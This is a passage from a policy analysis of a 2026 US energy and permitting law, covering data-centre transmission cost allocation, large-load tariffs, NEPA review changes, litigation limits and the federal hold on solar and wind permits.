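### What FERC has to write

FERC's new work under this title includes writing rules on advanced equipment and on what large loads pay, and implementing the new requirements for planning and cost allocation. The act also covers how small resources, such as home batteries, participate in wholesale markets. FERC must do all this alongside the work on generator queues that section 2110 requires.

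The act sets FERC a timetable for issuing the rule on data centres' transmission costs. Once FERC issues it, grid operators and utilities must propose new tariffs, and FERC must approve them. MISO, for example, took two and a half years to apply Order 2023 to a cluster. If FERC issued a transmission rule at the end of 2027 and compliance took as long, the new terms would take effect in mid-2030, and lines planned under them would open much later.

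### Making data centres pay for transmission

Utilities usually combine the costs of all their transmission lines and charge all customers similar rates. Suppose the existing grid costs $100 million a year and serves 1,000 MW of demand, so customers pay $100,000 per megawatt. Connecting a 500 MW data centre then requires upgrades that cost another $80 million a year. If everyone pays the new average of $120,000 per megawatt, the data centre pays $60 million and existing customers pay $120 million, which is $20 million more than before.

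Section 2107 of BAAJA is meant to prevent this. It requires utilities to charge data centres more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce what others pay, according to *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, a Grid Strategies white paper by Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026). In the example, the data centre would have to pay $80 million to leave other customers no worse off, and anything above that would lower their bills. The details of FERC's rule will determine how much it pays in practice.

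Goggin and colleagues estimate that data centres could contribute $55 billion to transmission costs under the BAAJA bill as introduced, $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, gives the period as the next decade, so the extra money would average $3.5 billion a year. Spread over the roughly 4,000 TWh that other customers use annually, it would save a typical household about $10 a year. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures helped to fund the estimate, which does not reflect the tighter rules on data centres that senators added to the bill in November.

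The follow-up bill may loosen section 2107 because it would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services. The environmental law group Earthjustice, which Johnson quotes, warns that the exemption might cover cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude, though it calls the effect uncertain. The concern is reasonable because Earthjustice reads the exemption as covering "information services", which federal communications law already defines broadly enough to include storing and processing data over a network. If the bill uses that definition, many of the data centres that section 2107 was meant to cover could argue that they are exempt.

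### The House's ratepayer bill

The House passed a different measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 to 3 in September 2026. It concerns data centres with demand of at least 100 MW and covers more of their costs than section 2107 does. It is far less binding, however, because it would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, under which state regulators must consider certain federal standards but may decline to adopt them. Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican who sponsored the bill with Florida Democrat Kathy Castor, said it "does not impose a federal mandate", according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*.

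| | BAAJA section 2107 | Ratepayer Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since 3 December 2026 | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate in September |
| Who must act | FERC, on transmission costs | State utility regulators |
| Binding duty | Make data centres pay for the transmission they need | Consider a standard, with no duty to adopt it |
| Power plants and local distribution | Mostly voluntary steps for states | Included in the standard |

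Senator Heinrich, who co-wrote BAAJA, had his own bill, the GRID Savings Act, which covered only transmission and worked through FERC (Latitude Media). The House bill stalled when a Senate Democrat objected that it did not go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). The House bill would probably have had little practical effect. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected it to "largely reinforce" a change that states had already begun (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

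### How large-load tariffs work

States have mostly made this change through large-load tariffs, which set special terms for very large customers. These tariffs deal with the risk that ordinary customers will have to pay for lines and substations built for a data centre that opens late, uses less power than planned or never opens.

Ohio's regulators approved one of the first such tariffs in July 2025, for data centres above 25 MW served by the utility AEP Ohio. The customer must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less. For example, a 300 MW data centre that draws only 100 MW is billed for 255 MW. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years for the data centre to build up to full size. A developer must show that it can afford these payments, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels the project.

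The terms also make it expensive to keep duplicate requests open. After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio said its data-centre requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that the tariffs are spreading, but that public opposition to data centres, changing state policies and the way utilities make money all complicate them. A utility that profits from building for data centres has little reason to insist on terms that drive them away, so state commissions have to be willing to insist on those terms.

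Even a strict tariff may not cover the cost of power plants that other companies build. The Energy Department told FERC in October that PJM should be able to track which large projects open and which are scaled back, delayed or cancelled. That tracking could help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

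### Why regional upgrades are hard to assign

A utility can usually identify who needs a new substation beside a data centre, but identifying who needs a large line 150 miles away is much harder. Several data centres, ordinary growth in demand and the closure of an old power plant may all have contributed to the overload that the line is meant to relieve. If any one of these had been absent, the line might have been unnecessary, so each customer can plausibly blame the others. The line will also bring some benefit to people who did not contribute to the overload.

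PJM spreads half the cost of its largest new lines across the region according to each utility area's peak demand, and assigns the other half according to how much each area uses the line. Suppose a $1 billion line is needed mainly for data centres in one area, which has 10% of the region's peak demand and accounts for 60% of the line's use. That area would pay $50 million of the first half and $300 million of the second, or $350 million in total. Customers elsewhere would pay the remaining $650 million.

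A state could use a large-load tariff to make the data centres cover all of the $350 million, but it cannot make them cover the $650 million that PJM charges in other areas, often in other states. Only FERC can change that formula. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's large-load order to PJM had not addressed how to allocate the cost of network upgrades. Section 2107 clearly instructs FERC to deal with the problem, but it is still difficult to decide which customers caused an upgrade.

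### Objections and replies

BAAJA's most sensitive change for state regulators is the loss of control over routes. A state answers to its own residents, so it may have good reasons to refuse a line that takes their land and delivers most of its power elsewhere. BAAJA's supporters reply that a state reasoning this way can deny cheaper power to several others. Both arguments are fair accounts of the Grain Belt dispute. A federal permit is easier to defend when FERC issues it after the state has had a real chance to decide, as the one-year wait allows, and when landowners have enforceable protections.

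The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that some critics of changes to cost allocation argue consumers could pay more without directly benefiting. Harder replies that clear rules should lead to more collaboration and less "pointing the finger". The principle that costs should follow benefits also limits what FERC can charge a state that gains little. Some utilities have their own reason to oppose lines between regions, because cheaper imported power competes with their plants.

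Kircher and Cha object that FERC's firm duty to protect customers from data-centre costs covers only transmission, which is about 15% of a typical retail bill. Protection from the other costs depends on state commissions, and utilities often have a lot of influence over them. This is the strongest criticism of section 2107, though a federal law that set retail rates directly would upset a division of federal and state authority that dates from 1935. Kircher and Cha also point out that the section doesn't protect gas customers if data centres push up the price of gas or the cost of pipelines.

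Their third concern is that higher grid charges could push developers to build their own gas plants. The charges are too small to make this likely in most cases. In the earlier example, the full cost of upgrades came to $160,000 a year per megawatt, less than 2% of what Cleanview estimates an AI data centre earns, so developers should care more about how quickly they can connect to the grid than about the price.

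Others object that the rules single out data centres. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) agrees that large customers should pay for the upgrades they need, but wants the same standard for any customer of 100 MW or more. An aluminium smelter can require the same new line as a data centre that draws equal power from the same substation, so charging only the data centre is hard to justify on cost alone. The practical reason to start with data centres is that they account for most of the new demand.

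## Environmental review under NEPA and the exemptions from it

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental harm a project would cause, but an agency that has properly described the harm may still approve the project. Since 2023, Congress, the courts and the Trump administration have all reduced what agencies must study, and BAAJA reduces it further.

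### What triggers a review

Projects usually trigger NEPA review by using federal land, needing a federal permit or receiving federal money. Before BAAJA, the definition of a major federal action in the U.S. Code's *§ 4336e. Definitions* excluded non-federal projects with no or minimal federal funding or involvement.

If a developer building a solar farm on private farmland asks the Energy Department to guarantee a loan for half the cost, the department would normally review the whole solar farm, because it has to decide whether to back the project. If the developer pays for everything privately but needs an access road across a quarter-mile of federal land, the Bureau of Land Management decides only on the road. Agencies and courts have argued for decades over how much of the private project belongs in such a review. Ordinary tax credits have not usually triggered NEPA, because a company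 claims them on its tax return and no agency decides whether the plant should be built.

### The three levels of review

An agency first checks whether the project fits a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that an agency or Congress has already exempted from detailed review. The Energy Department, for example, has exclusions for some batteries and solar arrays on land already disturbed by development. Staff also check for extraordinary circumstances, such as a protected species on the site, that would make a normally harmless action harmful. If the project fits an exclusion and staff find no such circumstances, the review ends.

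If no exclusion fits and the agency does not know whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. This shorter study ends either in a finding of no significant impact, which lets the project go ahead, or in a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement. Agencies often reach a finding of no significant impact by requiring changes to the project, such as moving panels away from a stream.

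For a full environmental impact statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public what it should study. Specialists survey wildlife, water, archaeological sites and other resources, and the agency compares the proposal with alternatives, including not building it. Under the rules in force until 2025, the agency then published a draft, took comments for at least 45 days, answered them in a final statement and waited at least 30 days before signing a record of decision.

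The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were full environmental impact statements. The table combines the GAO's figures with later official data and the limits Congress set in 2023.

| Level | Approximate share of reviews | Limits since 2023 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
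| Categorical exclusion | 95% | None | One or two days at the Energy Department, 177 days on average at the Forest Service in 2012 |
| Environmental assessment | Under 5% | One year, 75 pages | About 13 months on average at the Energy Department, 19 at the Forest Service |
| Environmental impact statement | Under 1% | Two years, 150 pages (300 if unusually complex) | Average of 4.5 years and median of 3.5 for 2010 to 2018 |

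The Forest Service took almost six months on average to apply a categorical exclusion, so moving a project to a lower level of review does not guarantee a quick decision.

### Why the published averages differ

The White House puts the average permitting review for an energy project at 4.5 years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). That matches a figure published in 2020 by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA. CEQ timed 1,276 environmental impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018, counting from the notice of intent to the record of decision. Many were for highways, forests or military bases. If this is the source of the White House figure, then 4.5 years is the average for the slowest type of review across the whole government. Most energy projects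 never need that type of review.

The median in the same data was a year shorter than the average, because a few very long reviews raise the average. A quarter of CEQ's statements took less than 2.2 years and a quarter took more than six.

Agencies have completed full statements faster since then. The median time for those finished in 2024 was a little over two years, according to CEQ's January 2025 update. Some of the improvement may come from agencies doing more of the work before they publish the notice of intent, because the official measure starts with that notice. It leaves out, for example, a year that a developer spends on wildlife surveys beforehand.

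Other figures measure the time until a project starts operating. Joule Post cites a study by Resources for the Future, an economics research institute, which found that solar and wind projects with full environmental impact statements took 38 months to reach operation if nobody challenged them in court. The median time from a grid connection request to operation is about 4.5 years, which matches the White House's figure only by coincidence. Adding the two would be wrong, because developers can pursue a grid connection and a federal permit at the same time.

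Final environmental impact statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, according to CEQ. The 150-page limit excludes citations and appendices, so agencies can meet it partly by moving analysis into appendices.

### How review narrowed from 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 Congress made its first large revision of NEPA as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *How Does the Fiscal Responsibility Act Reform Permitting and Environmental Review?* (2023) says the deal included several changes that the center's own task force had recommended in 2021. Congress set page limits and deadlines for reviews, provided for a lead agency on projects that need several approvals, and let developers draft their own reviews under an agency's supervision. It also limited NEPA to actions under "substantial" federal control, where older rules had covered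 actions "potentially subject to" federal control. Mondaq's *Top 10 Changes in the Debt Ceiling Deal's NEPA Reforms* says the new wording will probably matter in practice.

CEQ had issued regulations binding on every agency since 1978, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court found that it had no authority to do so. On his first day in office, President Trump told CEQ to withdraw them, and the withdrawal took effect in April 2025. On 30 June 2025 the Interior Department, the Energy Department, FERC and several other agencies published their own replacement procedures. Many put most of the detail into handbooks, which they can change without a formal rulemaking, and stopped requiring a public comment period on draft environmental impact statements. A developer who needs approvals from three agencies may now face three sets of procedures.

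The Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on 29 May 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Federal regulators had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted them for not studying the effects of additional drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. The justices unanimously reversed. Five joined an opinion that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and that judges should give agencies substantial deference on what a statement covers and in how much detail. Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, reports that FERC later cited the ruling when it changed one of its requirements for environmental analysis.

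The decision probably helps gas pipelines more than solar farms. Pipeline opponents often want the agency to count emissions from the wells and power plants the pipeline connects, while most objections to a solar farm concern the site, such as harm to tortoises or archaeological remains. Transmission developers benefit too, since an agency has less reason to study every power plant that might later use a line.

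The Interior Department has cut its timetables the most. In April 2025 it adopted emergency procedures that allow 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 days for a full environmental impact statement. They apply to projects covered by President Trump's energy emergency declaration, which counts oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and geothermal heat as energy but leaves out wind and solar. In May 2025 the department approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. Two weeks is too short to survey a site for species that appear only in spring, so the review has to rely on data the developer or the agency already holds.

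The budget law of July 2025 added a paid option that is available regardless of energy type. A developer who pays 125% of the expected cost of a review is entitled to an environmental assessment within 180 days or a full environmental impact statement within a year.

In *What's Left of NEPA?*, the Berkeley law professor Farber (2026) found it remarkable that, by October 2026, permitting reformers still made weakening the act a top priority. His point has some force because most of the slow reviews in the averages above began under rules that no longer exist, so those averages overstate how much time changing the law further could save.

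### The executive orders on data centres

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on 23 July 2025. It defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. Such a project, or one that supplies it with power or equipment, qualifies for faster treatment if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of load, it protects national security, or the secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy chooses it.

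The order required agencies to list existing categorical exclusions that could cover qualifying projects and to work with CEQ on new ones. It also presumes that federal financial assistance below half of a project's cost does not amount to substantial federal control. If a $1 billion geothermal plant for a data centre received a $400 million federal loan, the loan alone would not trigger NEPA, though a lease on federal land still would. A court might reject the presumption in some cases, because the statute separately exempts projects with "no or minimal" federal funding and a $400 million loan is hard to describe as minimal.

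The order lists gas turbines, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, and other "dispatchable baseload" power sources. Transmission lines and substations also count, and batteries may count as backup power. Solar and wind are not on the list, although a solar farm could be large enough to qualify. One of about 300 MW would cost $500 million at the median price of $1.69 per watt that Joule Post cites.

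The order revoked one that President Biden had signed six months earlier, on 14 January 2025.

| | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Lease federal sites for leading AI data centres | Reduce reviews for qualifying projects anywhere, and offer federal sites |
| Power supply | Developers had to bring enough new clean generation | Favours gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal |
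| Environmental review | Study the common effects of AI data centres in advance | New exclusions, and a presumption that aid below half the cost does not trigger NEPA |
| Timetable | Construction by the start of 2026, full operation by the end of 2027 | No opening date |

A developer using private money on private land gains little from either order's changes to environmental review, since NEPA rarely applies to such projects. The July order also directed the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a nationwide permit for data centres. The Corps has since named data centres in its existing permit for commercial developments, which generally covers the loss of up to half an acre of wetlands or other waters.

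Federal sites have been the most visible result. The Energy Department listed 16 possible locations in April 2025, while the Biden order was still in force. The day after Trump replaced that order, the department chose four for data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases. Leasing these sites requires NEPA review, but the developer deals with one landowner that wants the project. Many of the sites also have decades of environmental surveys and strong grid connections, and the government usually does not need county zoning approval for its own land. However, old weapons and enrichment sites can be contaminated, and developers still have to find power for a new data centre there.

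### BAAJA's changes to NEPA

BAAJA's NEPA amendments took effect at signing, according to Joule Post, although agencies still have to rewrite their procedures. The most detailed public summary, by the Congressional Research Service, covers the bill as it was introduced. The Senate's substitute kept the headings of the NEPA sections but may have changed the details.

#### Purpose and scope

Section 1101 states that NEPA is a procedure for informing decisions and does not require any particular outcome, as the Supreme Court had long held. The U.S. Senate text also refers to effects on the human environment "of the United States", which may give agencies a reason to leave out effects abroad, possibly including part of the damage from greenhouse gases.

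Besides narrowing the trigger for review, section 1102 adds 15 definitions and requires agencies to limit a full statement to effects with a reasonably close causal link to the immediate project (Waters, 2026, *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*). Agencies would leave out effects that are speculative, distant in time or place, or caused by separate projects. This puts much of the Seven County ruling into the statute, so a later court could not easily reverse it. The same test might exclude some of a solar farm's benefits, such as lower emissions from a coal plant in another state.

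#### Exclusions and substitute reviews

Section 1105 lets an agency combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project. For example, if a developer wants federal support for a solar array with batteries, the agency can now use one exclusion for the array and another for the batteries instead of writing an assessment. It cannot combine overlapping exclusions that depend on size or cost, so two exclusions for projects of up to 10 acres could not be combined to cover a 20-acre project.

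Congress also created new exclusions directly. Johansson's *BAAJA and NEPA* (2026) lists certain gas pipeline work, some geothermal tests and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, supports the exclusion for reconductoring and a similar one for upgrading existing gas pipelines, although a bigger pipeline can raise gas use for decades.

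An agency can skip its own review if a completed state, tribal or other federal review is functionally equivalent. California, New York and Washington have environmental review laws modelled on NEPA, so a plant there could need one study instead of two overlapping ones. Most states have no such law. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, objects that it sets no standard for how good the substitute must be. The phrase "functionally equivalent" does set a loose standard, but its effect will depend largely on how strictly agencies define it in their new procedures.

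The lead agency's choice of review now binds the other agencies. If the Bureau of Land Management decides that a solar farm fits a categorical exclusion, the Army Corps cannot require an environmental assessment for it. A developer may ask for a full environmental impact statement instead of an assessment. That can be safer for a large plant, because if the agency starts with an assessment and then finds significant effects, it has to begin a second, longer study.

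#### Deadlines and penalties

The U.S. Senate bill as introduced gave agencies 21 days to choose a lead agency and set one-year permit deadlines for more than 40 types of energy project. According to Bookbinder, developers can go to court to enforce deadlines at each step, and agencies that miss them face penalties. Senior career officials with a role in the review must spend at least half of each working week fixing the delay. Agency heads other than the secretary of defence may not travel more than 25 miles on official business until their agency has finished the review and every outstanding authorisation. The bill defines an authorisation broadly enough to include consultations between agencies, so a late wildlife opinion could prolong the travel restriction.

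Bookbinder doubts that the penalties are constitutional. They also do not give agencies the biologists and archaeologists needed to do the reviews. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must authorise and then appropriate enough money to restore agencies' capacity. Without that money, an agency with a backlog can meet one developer's deadline by moving staff from another developer's project or by writing a less thorough review.

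#### Shared reviews and applications

Section 1107 covers programmatic documents, in which an agency studies a whole region or type of project once and then writes shorter reviews for individual sites. In December 2024, for example, the Bureau of Land Management completed a plan for solar power in 11 western states that identified about 31 million acres where developers could apply to build. Section 1108 covers agencies' use of each other's exclusions, and section 1109 covers applications for authorisations. Section 1104 encourages agencies to use common data standards so that they can reuse surveys in later reviews.

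BAAJA also writes public comment into the statute, according to the Institute for Progress, which supports the act. This partly restores the comment periods that agencies removed from their procedures in 2025. But the act also restricts lawsuits by shortening the time to sue and limiting what a court can order, as the next section explains.

### Water, wildlife and historic sites

Developers often deal with other environmental laws during a NEPA review. BAAJA changes three of them.

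Nationwide permits for small fills under the Clean Water Act now last ten years instead of five, according to Joule Post. This gives some certainty to solar developers whose construction runs past the old expiry date, but the Army Corps of Engineers will reconsider the combined effect of thousands of small fills half as often. States also have less power to block federally permitted projects that could pollute their waters. They need clear and convincing evidence to refuse certification, and they must decide within nine months on specified gas and transmission projects. Gas pipelines gain the most, because states have used certification to stop several of them. Seventeen state attorneys general raised legal concerns about the change on 9 November, according to C2ES Action (2026), the lobbying partner of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions. The group supported the bill but acknowledged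 that the states' letter raised hard questions.

Formal consultation over a protected species normally takes up to 135 days, though agencies and developers often agree to extend it. BAAJA shortens the timetable and ties it to the NEPA deadline. States can also take over some consultation duties from federal wildlife agencies. States with experienced biologists might work faster, but those that want a project's tax revenue have a reason to be lenient.

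The National Historic Preservation Act requires agencies to consider damage to historic places, including sites sacred to tribes. According to the Institute for Progress, BAAJA puts the duty to consult into the statute but gives agencies more control over the decision and limits lawsuits. A separate section covers funding for tribal preservation officers, who often have too few staff to answer every request in time.

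### Comparison with the SPEED Act

The House passed a narrower bill, the SPEED Act, by 221 to 196 in December 2025. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), the conservative clean-energy group ClearPath Action describes BAAJA as building on the SPEED Act and the PERMIT Act, a House bill about the Clean Water Act.

| | SPEED Act | BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed the House in December 2025 | Law since 3 December 2026 |
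| Laws amended | NEPA | NEPA and the laws on water, species, historic sites, transmission and energy leasing |
| Effects studied | Limited to those closely linked to the project | Similar |
| Other agencies | Bound if the lead agency finds no review is needed | Bound by the lead agency's choice of review |
| Time to sue | 150 days | 150 days |

*S.3224 The SPEED Act* (2026) would also stop an agency from withdrawing a finished environmental document unless a court ordered it to. BAAJA's fourth title instead protects the permit itself. The House bill could have shortened the review of a solar farm on federal land, but it would not have helped build the transmission line the farm might need. Largely for that reason, some Democrats who disliked the House bill's changes to NEPA accepted similar ones in BAAJA.

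### Whether the reviews are worth the time

A review can change a project for the better. At Ivanpah, a solar plant in California's Mojave Desert, a joint federal and state review in 2010 led the developer to shrink the design from 400 to 370 MW, partly to spare rare plants and habitat of the threatened desert tortoise. But the review badly underestimated how many tortoises lived there, and the Bureau of Land Management halted much of the work in 2011 after construction crews found far more. In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress "thank God for NEPA", because a review had kept the department from giving in to pressure to choose a reactor technology for making weapons material. He had come to think that choice would have been a mistake.

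Reviews also notify people near a site and give them time to respond. Bookbinder argues that campaigners use this time to organise and inform the public, and that shorter deadlines will give them less of it. He considers this a loss even if nobody sues. Developers see the same months as a costly delay, and both views are right. Notice and time to respond matter most to people with little influence over their county government or the company, and to tribes whose sacred places lie on federal land.

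Critics of NEPA can point out that a review seldom changes the decision. Bookbinder himself writes that an agency ordered to redo a faulty review will probably reach the same result. If so, the second review mostly adds delay. The effect of the first review is harder to judge, because developers who expect one may avoid the worst sites before they apply, and nobody can count the bad projects that were never proposed.

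Delaying clean power also does more harm than delaying the dams and highways of 1970 did. If a new solar farm would displace gas, a two-year wait means burning that gas for two more years, and the agency deciding on the solar farm does not have to count its own delay as an environmental harm. Data-centre developers often build on-site gas plants instead, and these may not need NEPA review.

It is less clear how much of that time is due to the law itself. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) studied more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions and found that the fastest quarter of full environmental impact statements took less time than the slowest quarter of environmental assessments. They attributed much of the delay to staff shortages, unstable budgets, waits for information from applicants and the need to comply with other laws. Forest projects differ from power plants, and the agency's most difficult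 projects also get its longest reviews. Still, if the level of review were the main cause of delay, the two groups would overlap much less. Funding staff and shared regional surveys therefore looks like better value than adding more exemptions, because it saves time without giving up the information that reviews provide.

Estimates of how BAAJA will affect emissions differ for a related reason. The modelling that C2ES Action cites shows emissions falling, but modelling by the Natural Resources Defense Council shows them rising if the Trump administration keeps its tariffs and continues to block clean energy while favouring fossil fuels (*What's in the Permitting Bill?*, 2026). The two results are compatible because a shorter review helps every project that officials are willing to approve, but not solar projects whose applications they won't process.

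## Lawsuits, political holds and cancelled permits

A solar developer can lose a permit even after it has been granted. Opponents can ask a court to overturn it, and a hostile administration can revoke it. Officials can also leave an application unanswered, which may ruin a project as surely as a refusal and gives the developer less to challenge. BAAJA addresses all three risks. It clearly restricts what judges can do about a flawed environmental review, but its limits on officials depend on exceptions that courts have yet to interpret.

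### How often opponents sue

The two best-known studies of NEPA lawsuits predate the Supreme Court's Seven County ruling of May 2025, in which the Court told judges to defer more to agencies. In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Stanford researchers Bennon and Wilson (2023) examined 355 energy and transport projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28% of them, and 89% of those disputes included a NEPA claim. Solar farms had the highest litigation rate at 64%, followed by pipelines at 50%, wind farms at 38% and transmission lines at 31%.

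The solar figure covers only solar farms that needed a full statement, and few do. In *Permitting Reform's False Choice* (2024), Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, found that fewer than 5% of wind and solar projects from 2010 to 2021 needed one. If opponents sued over two-thirds of that 5%, lawsuits over full statements affected about 3% of all projects. But the 3% figure understates how much the risk matters for data centres, because the solar farms that need full statements tend to be very large plants on federal land.

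Chiappa, Nordhaus and colleagues (2024) wrote *Understanding NEPA Litigation* for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building. They examined 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts heard between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. On average, the appeal ended 4.2 years after the agency published its environmental review. Non-profit groups brought 72% of the cases.

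Not all of those 4.2 years are lost construction time, because a developer can usually keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop. The sample also leaves out cases that ended in a trial court, which tend to be shorter, and includes many about logging and other management of public land. But a lawsuit can stop a project even without a judge's order. If agencies lose one appeal in five, a bank may not want to lend $500 million to a half-built solar farm whose right-of-way a court could cancel.

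Agencies' chances in court have probably improved since these studies. Bookbinder, the environmental lawyer who opposed BAAJA, writes that judges have become far more reluctant to cancel permits over an inadequate review, especially since Seven County. The older figures therefore probably overstate developers' current risk, which weakens the case for further limits on lawsuits.

### What section 1110 changes

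Section 1110 of BAAJA gives opponents 150 days to challenge an environmental review. NEPA has no deadline of its own, so most lawsuits previously came under the six-year limit for civil claims against the federal government in section 2401(a) of title 28 of the U.S. Code.

Some projects already had shorter time limits for lawsuits. Inside Climate News' *SPEED Act Passes in House Despite Changes That Threaten Clean Power Projects* reports a two-year limit for transport projects, but a two-year limit also applied to large energy projects in FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates permits for major infrastructure. Highway projects could already have a limit of 150 days. BAAJA also shortens the FAST-41 limit for approvals that agencies announce after the act took effect.

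| | Most projects before BAAJA | Under section 1110 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Six years | 150 days |
| Who may sue | Anyone the decision harms, over an issue that anyone raised in comments | People who commented, over issues they raised themselves, if they can show direct harm |
| First court | Usually a federal trial court | A federal appeals court |
| If the review is inadequate | The court could cancel the permit or leave it in place | The agency must correct the review, and the permit stays in force |

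The table draws partly on Bookbinder's reading of the bill as introduced. Joule Post confirms that the signed law includes the filing window, the comment requirement and the limit on remedies. The comment requirement does not apply to projects whose comment periods came before the act took effect, according to *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, which Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees wrote in November.

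Suppose the Bureau of Land Management approves a solar farm in Nevada on 1 February 2027. Opponents have until 1 July 2027 to sue, whereas previously they would have had until 2033. A conservation group that commented only on desert tortoises cannot sue over groundwater, even if a neighbouring landowner raised that problem and the agency ignored it. If the group wins on tortoises, the agency must redo that part of the review, but the developer can continue building.

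Sending cases directly to an appeals court may save developers more time than the shorter filing window, because it removes a stage of litigation. The shorter window should make little difference to organised opponents. Bookbinder concedes that 150 days is more than enough for anyone who followed the review, and that opponents try to sue quickly anyway. He also notes that they can start a case in an appeals court with just a one-page petition and file their detailed arguments months later.

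### Access to the courts

The critics mainly object to the new limit on remedies. Law professors Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues (2026) warned the House in a letter, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, that developers could build projects that agencies had approved illegally. In a memo on the original bill, Bookbinder adds that judges could not issue a preliminary injunction to halt work over a NEPA violation while the case continued. To get one under another law, opponents would have to show a "substantial likelihood" of winning, a harder test than before.

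Agencies have less reason to write a good review if they know that a bad one cannot make a project lose its permit. In *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Bookbinder (2026) suggests that an agency could approve a coal plant after a two-page statement finding no significant effects. At worst, a court would order the agency to do more work on the review while construction continued. The act also lets agencies disregard research published after they announce a review, even if someone submits it before the comment deadline.

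Supporters answer that opponents can still use other laws. The lobbying group C2ES Action commissioned a memo from the law firm Arnold & Porter on the text the Senate passed, which became law. The firm concluded that BAAJA leaves courts' powers under those laws largely unchanged, with some exceptions. For example, a judge could still cancel a permit that breached the Endangered Species Act. The firm also expects NEPA reviews to remain a meaningful part of the evidence agencies prepare to defend their permits.

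Under one important exception, according to Bookbinder, a court can order the Army Corps of Engineers to fix a flawed permit to fill a wetland only if there is an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment. Camacho and colleagues also object that developers can sue to speed up a decision, while a community cannot get a court to pause a project for violating NEPA or historic preservation law.

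The critics have the better argument on remedies. Judges could already leave a permit in force when a mistake was minor, and BAAJA requires them to do so even when it is serious. A corrected review can do little to protect the tortoises under a solar project once the panels are in place. Section 1110 clearly helps solar developers, though, by making their permits safer collateral for a loan. Gas developers get the same benefit whenever their projects need NEPA review.

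### The federal hold on solar and wind

Lawsuits by opponents are a smaller problem for solar developers than the federal government's reluctance to approve their projects. On 15 July 2025 the Interior Department issued an internal memo requiring almost every decision on solar and wind to go through three offices, ending with that of the secretary, Doug Burgum. It listed nearly 70 types of action, including leases, rights-of-way, access roads and wildlife consultations. Local offices had previously handled many of these. The department said it was ending preferential treatment for unreliable energy sources that depended on subsidies.

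An order on 1 August required officials to consider how much energy a project would produce per acre. A solar farm needs far more land than a gas plant or reactor of the same output, so the comparison disadvantages solar even where nobody else wants the land. Three weeks later, President Trump wrote on social media, "We will not approve wind or farmer destroying Solar."

The memo also affected projects on private land. Suppose a developer leases farmland for a 200 MW solar farm and needs to fill a small wetland to build a road. Filling the wetland requires a permit from the Army Corps, which is not part of the Interior Department. But if the work may affect a protected bat, the Corps must first consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which is. The service's biologists might finish their opinion in weeks, but under the memo they could not send it until the secretary's office had approved it,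 so the permit would be delayed.

The service also blocked solar and wind developers from using an online tool that shows which protected species may live near a site. Developers could still hire their own biologists, but many use the tool to choose layouts that don't require consultation. In December 2025, more than 140 solar companies complained to congressional leaders that the department's procedures had almost stopped permitting. A solar farm that needs no federal approval or consultation can avoid the hold.

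#### Esmeralda

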